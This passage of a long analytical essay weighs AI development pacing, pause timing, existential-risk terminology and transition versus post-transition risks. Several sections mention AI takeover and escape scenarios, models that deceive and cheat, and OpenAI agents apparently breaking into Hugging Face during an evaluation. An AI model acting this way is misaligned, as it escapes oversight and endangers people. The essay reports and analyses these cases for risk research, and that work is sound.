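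The best launch date also depends on age and health. By the undiscounted formula, someone with ten years to live should accept a launch risk of 48%, and someone with 60 years left only 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because many of them are old, sick or poor.

### Fast to the harbour, slow to the berth

The formula so far is based on a steady rate of safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

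A pause is most valuable during that burst. Bostrom finds that the best pause often lasts a few months to a few years, and that it can be worth hurrying through the earlier period to reach the burst. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

How long to pause should depend on what people learn from testing. In one version of his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a constant 10% risk would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, compared with 51% for a system with a constant 20% risk. Such tests are good at exposing terrible systems but often can't distinguish a fairly safe one from a rather dangerous one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

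Other medical progress could justify a longer wait. If ordinary research were about to slow ageing by 90%, people would have time to spend decades making AI safer. However, systems just short of AGI might spread biological weapons or provoke a war, which would make a long pause more dangerous.

Bostrom doesn't treat any of this as a policy recommendation, partly because a pause could go wrong in many ways. An exemption for national security might push AI work into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, or give a government the means to control much else. He is most comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up, but leads are now only a few months long.

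### Whose lives the calculation counts

Bostrom's calculation includes only people who already exist. If a launch killed everyone, the model would count the remaining years of about eight billion people, but not the lives of anyone who might have been born later. This leaves out most of what makes a catastrophe existential. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the wider question for future work. He also cites his 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delays reduce existential risk.

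In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this choice irresponsible. Bostrom's earlier work helped make the distant future a serious moral subject, and Häggström fears that policymakers will take the new calculation as advice. If critics call the calculation reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for which perspective he publishes first, because misaligned AI might arrive before he publishes the second paper.

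Häggström's other objections would apply even if only living people mattered. Bostrom's model measures how long and how well people live, but most people also care what happens after their deaths. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Surgeons need their patients' permission, and Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

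In reply to similar criticisms from other readers, Bostrom said he wouldn't defend the perspective as correct or as his all-things-considered view, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He added that governments, though inconsistent, act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The paper argues that the effects of concern for relatives roughly cancel out, because old people want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people want an earlier one for their grandparents'.

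The reply about governments has some merit, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Suppose the model is changed so that each person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 extra years of their own life, and humanity would otherwise survive without superintelligence. The threshold for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to 49%. If each person values humanity's survival as much as 14,000 extra years, the threshold is about 9%. Nobody has measured how much the average person values it, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about what living people want, even though the arithmetic about how long they would live is correct.

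### What a slower takeoff buys

Binder and Bostrom both treat the launch as a single event. Gan models a longer takeoff, in which slowing down adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless people use the time to reduce both.

In Gan's scenario, a rule that cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of a laboratory's computing power lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the extra year raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

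The exception is a pause at the very start, which can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything, because the laboratory keeps acquiring chips while it waits. The first model isn't very dangerous to keep running, and the extra chips later let the laboratory pass through the dangerous levels faster. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The benefit could disappear if step risk rises more than in proportion to speed, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model allows. Bostrom worries about this kind of rapid leap after a pause.

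In the simpler case where development resumes at its old pace, Gan values a short pause at

m × A − w

per month. Here m is the proportion of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of running the current model for another month. At the start of the takeoff, m is about 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause saves about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. If research taught nobody anything, m would be zero and the pause would only add risk.

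The value of m matters most when regulators promise both to keep the monthly hazard under a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. The limit on delay is meant to keep a foreign rival from taking the lead. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is about 5% a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times before the takeoff ends.

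Gan shows that a laboratory could keep both promises by learning first. For the first 12 months, it puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

| | Full speed | Learning first |
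|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff | 18 months | 30 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 8% |
| Value of services lost over five years | None | 13% |

The 8% risk assumes that safety research is 69% as productive as in Gan's main scenario, which is just enough for both of this policy's promises to hold. At full productivity, the risk would be 2%. Customers would receive no service for 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money. If regulators could rule out anything below full productivity, they could use a version that withholds less service. Customers would then lose 4.1% of five-year services, and the risk would be 8%.

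If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises, because even 30 months spent only on safety research would not be enough. Between 57% and 69%, he doesn't know whether any policy would work.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% and the year of permitted delay both come from the AI Futures Project, which offered its risk figures only as examples. If full speed were much safer than the scenario assumes, learning first would save far less, though customers would lose the same services.

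### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom recommends a pause late in development, but in Gan's main scenario a pause at the start works at least as well as a later one. They disagree partly about how useful early safety research is. Gan's scenario assumes that a month of safety research produces as much knowledge at the beginning as at the end, and that its results protect every later model. Under these assumptions, a year-long pause at the start that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety work lowers the risk from 75% to 15%.

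Gan also tries assumptions closer to Bostrom's. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies to the final models, the best time to pause is about nine months in. Pausing then lowers the risk to 27%, only three percentage points below the 30% for pausing immediately, while waiting too long can raise it by far more. Three quarters of the danger in the full-speed scenario comes in the last three months, and after about month 16 a pause with ordinary safety spending makes matters worse.

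A late pause is risky because the laboratory already has the dangerous model. By the end of the full-speed scenario, the state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe for each month the laboratory is paused. A late pause needs containment that works, and Bostrom assumes that researchers can safely keep an AGI-capable system in a constrained environment while they study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. An early pause instead needs research on weak models that will still apply to strong ones.

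### Proposals for setting the pace

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the speed of AI development. The next month, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways to begin within the United States:

- **A temporary pause:** companies would stop improving their best models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
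- **Minimum shares:** at least 70% of computing power, for example, would serve outside customers and 25% would go to safety research, with the results published.
- **Older models for research:** companies could use AI in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk cap:** independent assessors would estimate the existential risk each company creates, and the government might limit it to 1% a month.

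The first three limit activities that inspectors can observe, and the AI Futures Project regards them as imperfect substitutes for limiting risk. Minimum shares would provide most of their extra time while models were still fairly weak, but the group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety. The nine-month rule comes closer to this because it slows development most when models are improving fastest.

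A risk cap covers state risk and step risk together. A company could meet it by training more slowly, but also by monitoring its models better, choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. It would have no reason to slow down when that didn't reduce the risk. The cap would also slow development if safety research proved less productive than expected. At half the productivity Gan assumes, his cap would delay development by 25 months, while fixed shares of computing power would keep the same timetable and let the risk rise.

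A cap of 1% a month still allows a lot of risk. Three companies that each ran that risk would together have about a 30% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year. The AI Futures Project itself notes that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. It proposes such a high figure because it expects even 1% to be hard to achieve during a rapid takeoff. The cap also depends on assessors who can estimate a risk that nobody has measured, and who can resist pressure from companies that want a low estimate and from officials who want to punish a particular firm.

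Critics of slowing AI development in one country usually object that a rival will overtake it. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. The United States would still lose some of its lead, since China also does its own research, but it would lose less.

### Amodei's delay

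Amodei applies similar reasoning to a real company in two essays from autumn 2026. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), explains why he now supports slowing down, though he saw little sense in it in 2023. Models then could barely act on their own, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, which makes them worth studying, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Binder's terms, r has risen, so a year of waiting now reduces the risk by more. Amodei also worries that AI is speeding up its own development, and METR's later measurements at Anthropic suggested that it was.

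In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Waiting could also leave people suffering from diseases that AI might have cured. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks very small. If alignment is much harder than Amodei thinks, a modest slowdown would leave most of the step risk in place.

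Amodei announced with the second essay that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to safety work, and that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

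Outsiders can't confirm most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that both the original training date and the new one come only from Anthropic. It adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a securities filing on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but it was five weeks old when it made headlines. OpenAI had also paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. He said companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls to work on in the time they gained.

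In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A postponement this short is plausible because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay, so it still makes some of the progress it would have made otherwise.

As a rough estimate from Gan's figures, if the whole takeoff started six weeks later and safety research continued at its usual rate, the probability of catastrophe in his scenario would fall from 75% to about 71%. A delay of two and a half days would lower it by only a quarter of a percentage point. These estimates leave out anything Anthropic achieves by working differently during the six weeks. For example, La Nación reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, which could make its existing models harder to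 steal or misuse, however short the delay to the next one.

Amodei's legislative proposals could have a larger effect. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can build its own successor without human involvement. The rule would apply to every generation, so over four generations the waits would total eight months to a year, though people could shorten the real delay by continuing the research themselves.

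## Why the two kinds of risk are confused in arguments about AI

Amodei's proposed waiting period might make a takeover less likely, but it would do little to protect citizens whose government stops needing them fifty years later. People who argue about AI risk often don't say which of these dangers they mean, so they can appear to disagree when they are talking about different periods.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the arguments of two guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The AI researcher Yann LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are manageable. He expects developers to build AI gradually, countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, and breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence, because that would require bug-free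 software for a hundred years or more. LeCun's reasons are mostly about the years in which AI is improving, but Yampolskiy wants a guarantee with no end date, and countermeasures that work for twenty years could still fail once in the next two hundred.

Such mix-ups explain only part of the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk from the podcast, and paired optimistic ones with pessimistic ones. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. But across all the podcast's topics, they also left about 40% of their definitions unstated.

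### One word for very different outcomes

The term "existential risk" covers both extinction and a permanently disappointing future. In most arguments about AI, extinction would come during the transition, after a system escapes control or somebody uses one to make a weapon. A disappointing future might involve no deaths, and people would live with it mainly after the transition. Evidence that AI won't kill everybody is therefore a poor reason to dismiss existential risk as a whole. The opposite mistake is to count every disappointing future to reach a high probability, and then talk as if everyone in those futures would be dead.

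Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, would reserve "existential risk" for extinction and call the other outcomes "societal-scale risks". According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, his reason is that people can agree more easily on what extinction is than on which other futures are as bad. Even extinction has unclear cases, such as a world in which everyone has replaced themselves with a digital copy. Critch also describes an earlier confusion, in which researchers who worried about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it, and then told colleagues that stopping self-driving cars from crashing was not really AI safety.

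Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. This is clearer than using a single word for all three, and it shows that ruling out one doesn't rule out the others. However, the endpoints don't specify when the harm would happen. Permanent disempowerment could result from a takeover next year or from a century of handing decisions to machines.

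### One number for two periods

People in the field often ask each other for a "p(doom)", a single probability that AI leads to disaster. Suppose someone expects a 10% risk of existential catastrophe during the transition and a 20% risk afterwards if humanity survives. The later risk applies only to the 90% of futures that get that far, so it adds 18 percentage points, for a total of 28%. Making the transition completely safe would lower the total to 20%, a drop of 8 points rather than 10, because catastrophe would still occur later in a fifth of the futures it saved.

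The table compares this person with two others who would give the same p(doom).

| | Risk in the transition | Risk afterwards, if humanity survives | p(doom) | Risk left if the transition were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried mostly about later | 10% | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| Worried mostly about the transition | 20% | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| Worried only about the transition | 28% | 0% | 28% | 0% |

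An estimate can be ambiguous even when it separates the two risks. "20% afterwards" might mean 20% of all futures, including those in which humanity has already failed. Adding the 10% risk during the transition would then give a total of 30%, and the risk remaining after a safe transition would be about 22%. A probability of doom "by 2100" also leaves out nearly all of the time after the transition.

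*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* presents an older set of Christiano's estimates, which put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Takeover by AI that humans build accounts for 15 percentage points. The other 7 are for cases in which that AI doesn't take over but builds smarter AI that eventually does. Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, account for 9.

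His broadest figure was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* also breaks this figure down into the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass deaths and 15% for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. His p(doom) was therefore 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question.

These figures still don't separate the two periods cleanly. The 7 points are for a takeover "some day further down the line", possibly long after the transition, yet they count towards a total for the first ten years. The 9% appears as "extinction" in one place and as the death of most people in another. There is also no figure for the chance that a world still doing well after ten years will fail later.

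One essayist, who used to put the probability of doom at 12%, now separates seven outcomes instead of giving a number. They range from people feeling useless beside better machines, through populations that shrink because states no longer need soldiers or workers, to extinction and torture. The distinctions affect what the essayist would choose. The essayist would prefer a 10% risk that humanlike AI kills everyone and builds a future 70% as good as humanity's own to a long pause with a 15% risk of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilisation. If the AI were going to fill the universe with something worthless, the essayist would choose the pause. Many people would reject the idea that killers could make up for their crime by building a good civilisation, but a single probability of doom leaves out the distinctions needed to have this argument.

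### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" to draw four different distinctions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. One definition they quote mixes the first two. It counts an issue as near-term if society is already "grappling with" it, which is about timing, but as long-term if it arises mainly with much more advanced AI, which is about capability.

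The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made this mistake when he answered Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts didn't expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important and practical it was to start work on the problem. Andrew Ng's remark that he worries about advanced AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars has a similar weakness. The comparison works only if advanced AI, like overpopulation on Mars, is both far off and hard to plan for.

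The labels "near-term" and "long-term" don't reliably show whether a risk belongs to the transition or to the settled world. A takeover is "long-term" in capability and severity, but it could happen soon if AI keeps improving at the pace METR measured at Anthropic. A biased algorithm that decides who gets welfare payments is "near-term" in date and capability, but Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether such injustices could have irreversible effects on inequality. They also suspect that having only two labels has led researchers to neglect everything in between, such as what whole sectors of society will look like in five to ten years. Gradual disempowerment would begin in that kind of intermediate period.

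### Sudden or gradual, during or after

Kasirzadeh contrasts *decisive* risk, an abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, with *accumulative* risk, the slow build-up of smaller harms towards a collapse. In the decisive case, a single superintelligence reaches every important system and nothing slows it down. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage some part of society, and the damage compounds.

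Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of all wealth, and fabricated media have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments that nobody trusts can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

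Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted the whole world. Interconnection is a good explanation of why a collapse might be global, but a weaker one of why it would be permanent, since the same connections can also bring help.

Decisive and accumulative risks can both arise either during the transition or in the world after it, though it is easy to assign decisive risks to the first period and accumulative risks to the second. The 2040 scenario is a gradual disaster of the transition, because all of it takes place within about fifteen years of rapid change. Disasters in the settled world can also be sudden.

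| | During the transition | In the settled world |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A model escapes during a race and takes control within months | Two stable powers fight an all-out nuclear war after a century of peace |
| **Gradual** | Unemployment, distrust and cyberattacks weaken society until a blackout brings it down | Citizens lose a little influence in each generation until elections decide nothing |

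Published lists of risks mix these questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes power concentration and value lock-in as accumulative risks, along with mass unemployment. But a coup can concentrate power overnight, and lock-in refers to how long a situation lasts, however quickly it arose. A gradual risk is also different from a state risk. Nuclear arsenals add risk every year they exist, even though a nuclear war might take only an afternoon.

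The difference affects which risks companies assess. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. It notes that leading laboratories typically base their capability assessments on sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and weapons of mass destruction. A laboratory could pass all of these assessments without examining either of the gradual cases in the table.

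### "Rogue AI is implausible, so there is no existential risk"

Some sceptics doubt that machines could escape human control, and conclude that AI poses no existential risk. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, answers that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever uses it. Even a perfectly obedient system could help its user kill people.

Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had attracted more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and whose leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have so far lacked. Developers can train their systems to refuse to help, but he cites researchers who needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an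 openly released model to give far more help with pandemic pathogens.

How bad this could get depends on whether some cheap and easily made technology could devastate civilisation, an idea Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen thinks such a "recipe for ruin" probably exists. An acquaintance he greatly respects considers it extremely unlikely, and Nielsen admits that neither can prove their case.

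This danger belongs to both periods. Superintelligence might discover in a few years what would otherwise have taken centuries, and people would still know about the discovery after progress slowed. Suppose no AI ever disobeys anyone, but a hundred groups could each make such a weapon, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of using it in any given year. The yearly risk is then about 1%, and the chance of getting through a century without one being used is only 37%.

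Christiano's figures also show how much the sceptics' argument leaves out. If he learned that AI would never take over, and kept the relative odds of all other outcomes the same, the risk of irreversible failure would still be about 31% (24 of the remaining 78 percentage points).

A better reply to Nielsen is that people have usually learned to control dangerous inventions as problems appeared, and could do so again with AI's help. He agrees that this will work well at first. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares AI to fire. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, including better materials and the cost of meeting building codes, and it never tried to make matches harmless. The comparison suggests that a society can live with a tool anyone could misuse. But nobody can burn down a continent with a match, and Nielsen expects AI to speed up new threats more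 than institutions can speed up defences.

### "Once alignment is solved, the rest follows"

*The Need for Better Terminology* acknowledges that its author had always assumed, without questioning it, that solving alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI, until Critch's comparison with pollution changed that. Each car takes its driver where the driver wants to go, but together the cars pollute the air, which nobody wanted. AI systems that each serve their own user could likewise cause a disaster that none of the users wanted.

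To get from solved alignment to a safe future, one needs several more premises:

- Everyone who can build dangerous AI uses the solution, including the least careful developers.
- It keeps working when AI systems design their own successors.
- The people whom the systems obey want things that everyone else can live with.
- Systems with different owners don't together cause harm that no owner intended.
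- Defences keep up with the dangerous discoveries that aligned systems make.
- Governments and companies go on serving people whose work they no longer need.

Careless developers are most dangerous during the transition, but the other premises also have to remain true in the settled world. A defender of the argument could say that aligned superintelligence would help people meet all these conditions. This is a reasonable hope for defence and for cooperation between willing owners, but aligned superintelligence doesn't help if its owner is a tyrant.

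Solving alignment could even make some of these problems arrive sooner. Critch points out that a company can't sell a powerful system that won't do what its customers want. Such systems will spread through the economy once somebody makes them reliable. Many owners might then be running many systems before anyone has worked out how those systems should interact. Critch therefore thinks researchers should study those interactions now, instead of waiting until they can align one system with one person.

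### Fear of AI or fear of the future

Robin Hanson suspects that many people who say they fear AI really fear that their descendants will be different from them. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), he assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy, and that this rate will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, people's descendants will soon have very different values, even without AI. At fifty times the present rate, someone with 40 years left would see 2,000 years' worth of change, and might come into conflict with much more powerful descendants.

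Hanson compares this with the scenario his readers fear most, in which one AI rapidly improves itself, conquers everything and kills everyone. The main differences he sees are that the descendants are machines, the change is faster, and a single AI is less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He considers the speed implausible and asks whether being made of metal can matter so much. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes part of the fear to prejudice against metal minds and part to fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AI will be like.

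In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the charge, people fear AI more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to murder people and overthrow governments, and because they think AI's values are more likely to make the long-run future worthless. Hanson rejects both reasons. However, murder and overthrow are mainly dangers of the transition, while AI's values would do most of their damage in the world that follows.

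Hanson's case is weak when applied to the transition. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AI will fill human jobs to the claim that it will have humanlike values, and takes for granted that laws will still protect people when AI has most of the power. One of Hanson's readers remarked that the death of all humans seems an important difference between the two scenarios. Fear of being killed in 2030 is different from disapproval of one's great-grandchildren's customs. Hanson replies by asking how sure anyone can be that human descendants, changing just as fast, wouldn't kill their elders too.

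Another reader defended Hanson by arguing that AI systems won't necessarily unite against humans, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which all AI systems act together. But AI systems fighting one another could be just as deadly for the people caught between them.

Hanson is more persuasive about the settled world. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that human values would drift a long way without AI. But he concludes that if the drift would make the future worthless, people who care about the future have a reason to guide it, whether their descendants are humans or machines. He is uneasy about this because it means exerting power over people who don't exist yet.

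People today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values permanently, which seems like a reason not to try to control future values. Carlsmith replies that almost any descendants would be glad to have the values they ended up with, even descendants who loved suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of today's values after careful thought. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have changed his mind if someone had explained the case against it. It is harder for Hanson to find this reassuring, because he doesn't think reasoning caused most of the change in values.

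### The argument stated once for each period

Splitting the case for existential risk from AI into two arguments makes it easier to see what evidence matters. Sienicki and Sienicki do something similar when they describe one chain of events leading to a catastrophe and another leading to permanent disempowerment. They insist that each step needs its own support, so that evidence of serious harm isn't treated as evidence of extinction.

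The argument about the transition has four premises:

1. Developers will soon build AI that could overpower human institutions, or help a small group to do so.
2. Some of this AI will pursue goals that nobody intended, or will serve people who want to do harm.
3. Tests, safeguards and governments will fail to stop it in time.
4. The damage will be global, and the survivors, if there are any, will be unable to repair it.

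METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes "soon" more plausible. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports the second premise, though on a small scale. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk support the third premise.

The fourth premise has no comparable evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who argues that humans would go extinct has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. A single accident, however large, usually couldn't explain this, but a takeover could, because the AI would still be there to prevent a recovery.

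The argument about the settled world has different premises:

1. Humanity survives the transition.
2. The world that follows has a serious defect, such as power in very few hands, people without influence, badly chosen values or a yearly risk of destruction that doesn't fall.
3. Nobody can correct the defect, either because rivals would overtake anyone who tried or because those who benefit from it are too strong.
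4. It lasts long enough to cost humanity most of what it could have achieved.

Nobody can observe this world yet, so the evidence comes from history and theory. People who accept the time of perils hypothesis expect the yearly risk to fall, but they can still worry that a safe world will be a bad one. The third premise is the most doubtful. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The history of weapons supports both sides. Armies went from muzzle-loading guns to nuclear weapons in about a century, which doesn't suggest much restraint, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. For the fourth premise, research on lock-in describes how an institution might last for millions of years, although none has come close.

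The same fact can make the transition safer and the world after it more dangerous. If alignment turned out to be easy, a takeover would be less likely, but people would probably trust AI with important decisions sooner. The arguments about the two risks also can't be tested on the same schedule. Outside evaluators could learn a lot about the premises of the transition argument within a year or two, but people may not discover a defect in the world after the transition until they have lost the power to correct it.

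### The case against a sharp division

The same causes operate in both periods. Competition can make laboratories neglect safety now and make states neglect their citizens later. A group that seizes power during the transition may still rule after it ends. Someone who studied each period separately could easily miss these connections.

Nielsen argues that a civilisation has to solve the alignment problem "over and over again". Even machines that had replaced humanity would still have to worry about newer machines replacing them. He regards loss of control over AI as one case of a broader problem, that science keeps discovering destructive abilities nobody expected. When the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert contributed to the explosion. Scientists in a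 settled world could make a similar mistake if they were still discovering things.

Kasirzadeh warns that separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps in which danger can build up unnoticed. Strictly dividing risks by period could have the same effect. Specialists in the transition might consider the unemployment and distrust in the 2040 scenario too minor to study, while specialists in the settled world might think they occur too early to be relevant.

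A shared cause also complicates the calculation in which a safe transition lowered the total risk from 28% to 20%. Suppose there is an even chance that the leading powers learn to cooperate. If they do, the risk is 2% during the transition and 5% afterwards. If they don't, the figures are 18% and 38%. The overall risks are still about 10% in the transition and 20% for those who survive it, for a total of 28%. A technical fix that made the transition safe without improving cooperation would leave a risk of about 22% rather than 20%, because most of the futures that survived the transition only because of the fix would be ones in which the powers don't cooperate. If the powers were certain to cooperate, the total would fall to about 7%, even without the fix.

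## What each kind of risk implies for priorities

People who want to reduce the risks from advanced AI have limited money and time, so they have to decide how much to spend on dangers that will arise only after the transition. A common answer is very little, and there is a good argument for it.

### The case for putting the transition first

If humanity dies out or permanently loses control during the transition, nobody will benefit from earlier work on the world after it. People who come through the transition safely can deal with the later dangers themselves, probably with much better tools, including aligned AI.

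Halving the transition risk can reduce total risk more than early work on a larger later risk, because survivors will also try to make their world safer. Suppose the transition carries a 10% risk, and the world afterwards carries a 20% risk if nobody tries to lower it. If survivors did nothing, halving the later risk now would cut total risk by 9 percentage points, and halving the transition risk would cut it by only 4. But if survivors would lower the later risk to 11% on their own, early work that brings it to 10% cuts total risk by only 0.9 points, while halving the transition risk cuts it by about 4.5.

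This argument depends on survivors being free to use their better tools. If a few people control the world by then, everyone else's good ideas may make no difference. The argument is therefore strongest for problems that later people could still fix, and weak for problems that would leave them unable to fix anything.

### Strategies in stages

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, has long argued for dealing with the transition first. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody yet knows what that future looks like, and people who rushed to lock one in would probably make catastrophic mistakes, so humanity needs a stable period in which to learn more. That period can't begin while AI might destroy humanity within decades, because people would have to make irreversible choices in a hurry. MIRI concluded that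 the first task is to end this "acute risk period".

MIRI expected people to need AI for this. Under its plan, a careful project with a clear technological lead would build an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed for a few science and engineering tasks, since every extra ability makes alignment harder. The results of those tasks would end the danger. MIRI knew of no project that met its standards. The plan also creates a risk for the later world, because a project strong enough to protect everyone might also be able to rule them. It therefore matters a great deal who leads the project.

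More recently, MIRI (2025) described its governance work as finding ways to halt the development of superintelligence. A halt provides time but doesn't end the acute risk period, because governments have to keep enforcing it. A halt with a 2% chance of breaking down each year has a 55% chance of lasting 30 years.

Ord's strategy has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, then holds a "long reflection" on what it wants, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages in which Ord splits the first phase into two tasks, preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. He compares preserving it to fighting the latest fire, and protecting it to changing institutions so that fire never again becomes a serious threat. Ord thinks people can do both at once, so his phases are a sequence for humanity as a whole,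 and not every individual has to work on the nearest danger.

To last indefinitely, humanity has to keep lowering the risk. Ord thinks a constant amount of effort might be enough, since an institution that manages risk well this century can also protect people in later centuries.

The long reflection is more controversial. Its supporters have suggested lengths from a few centuries to a million years. Hanson fears that the power protecting such a period could become permanent. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, he argues that ordinary choices by millions of people add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive global control than preventing nuclear war. He adds that people would come to prefer a static world, and that a small group could block any consensus to end the reflection.

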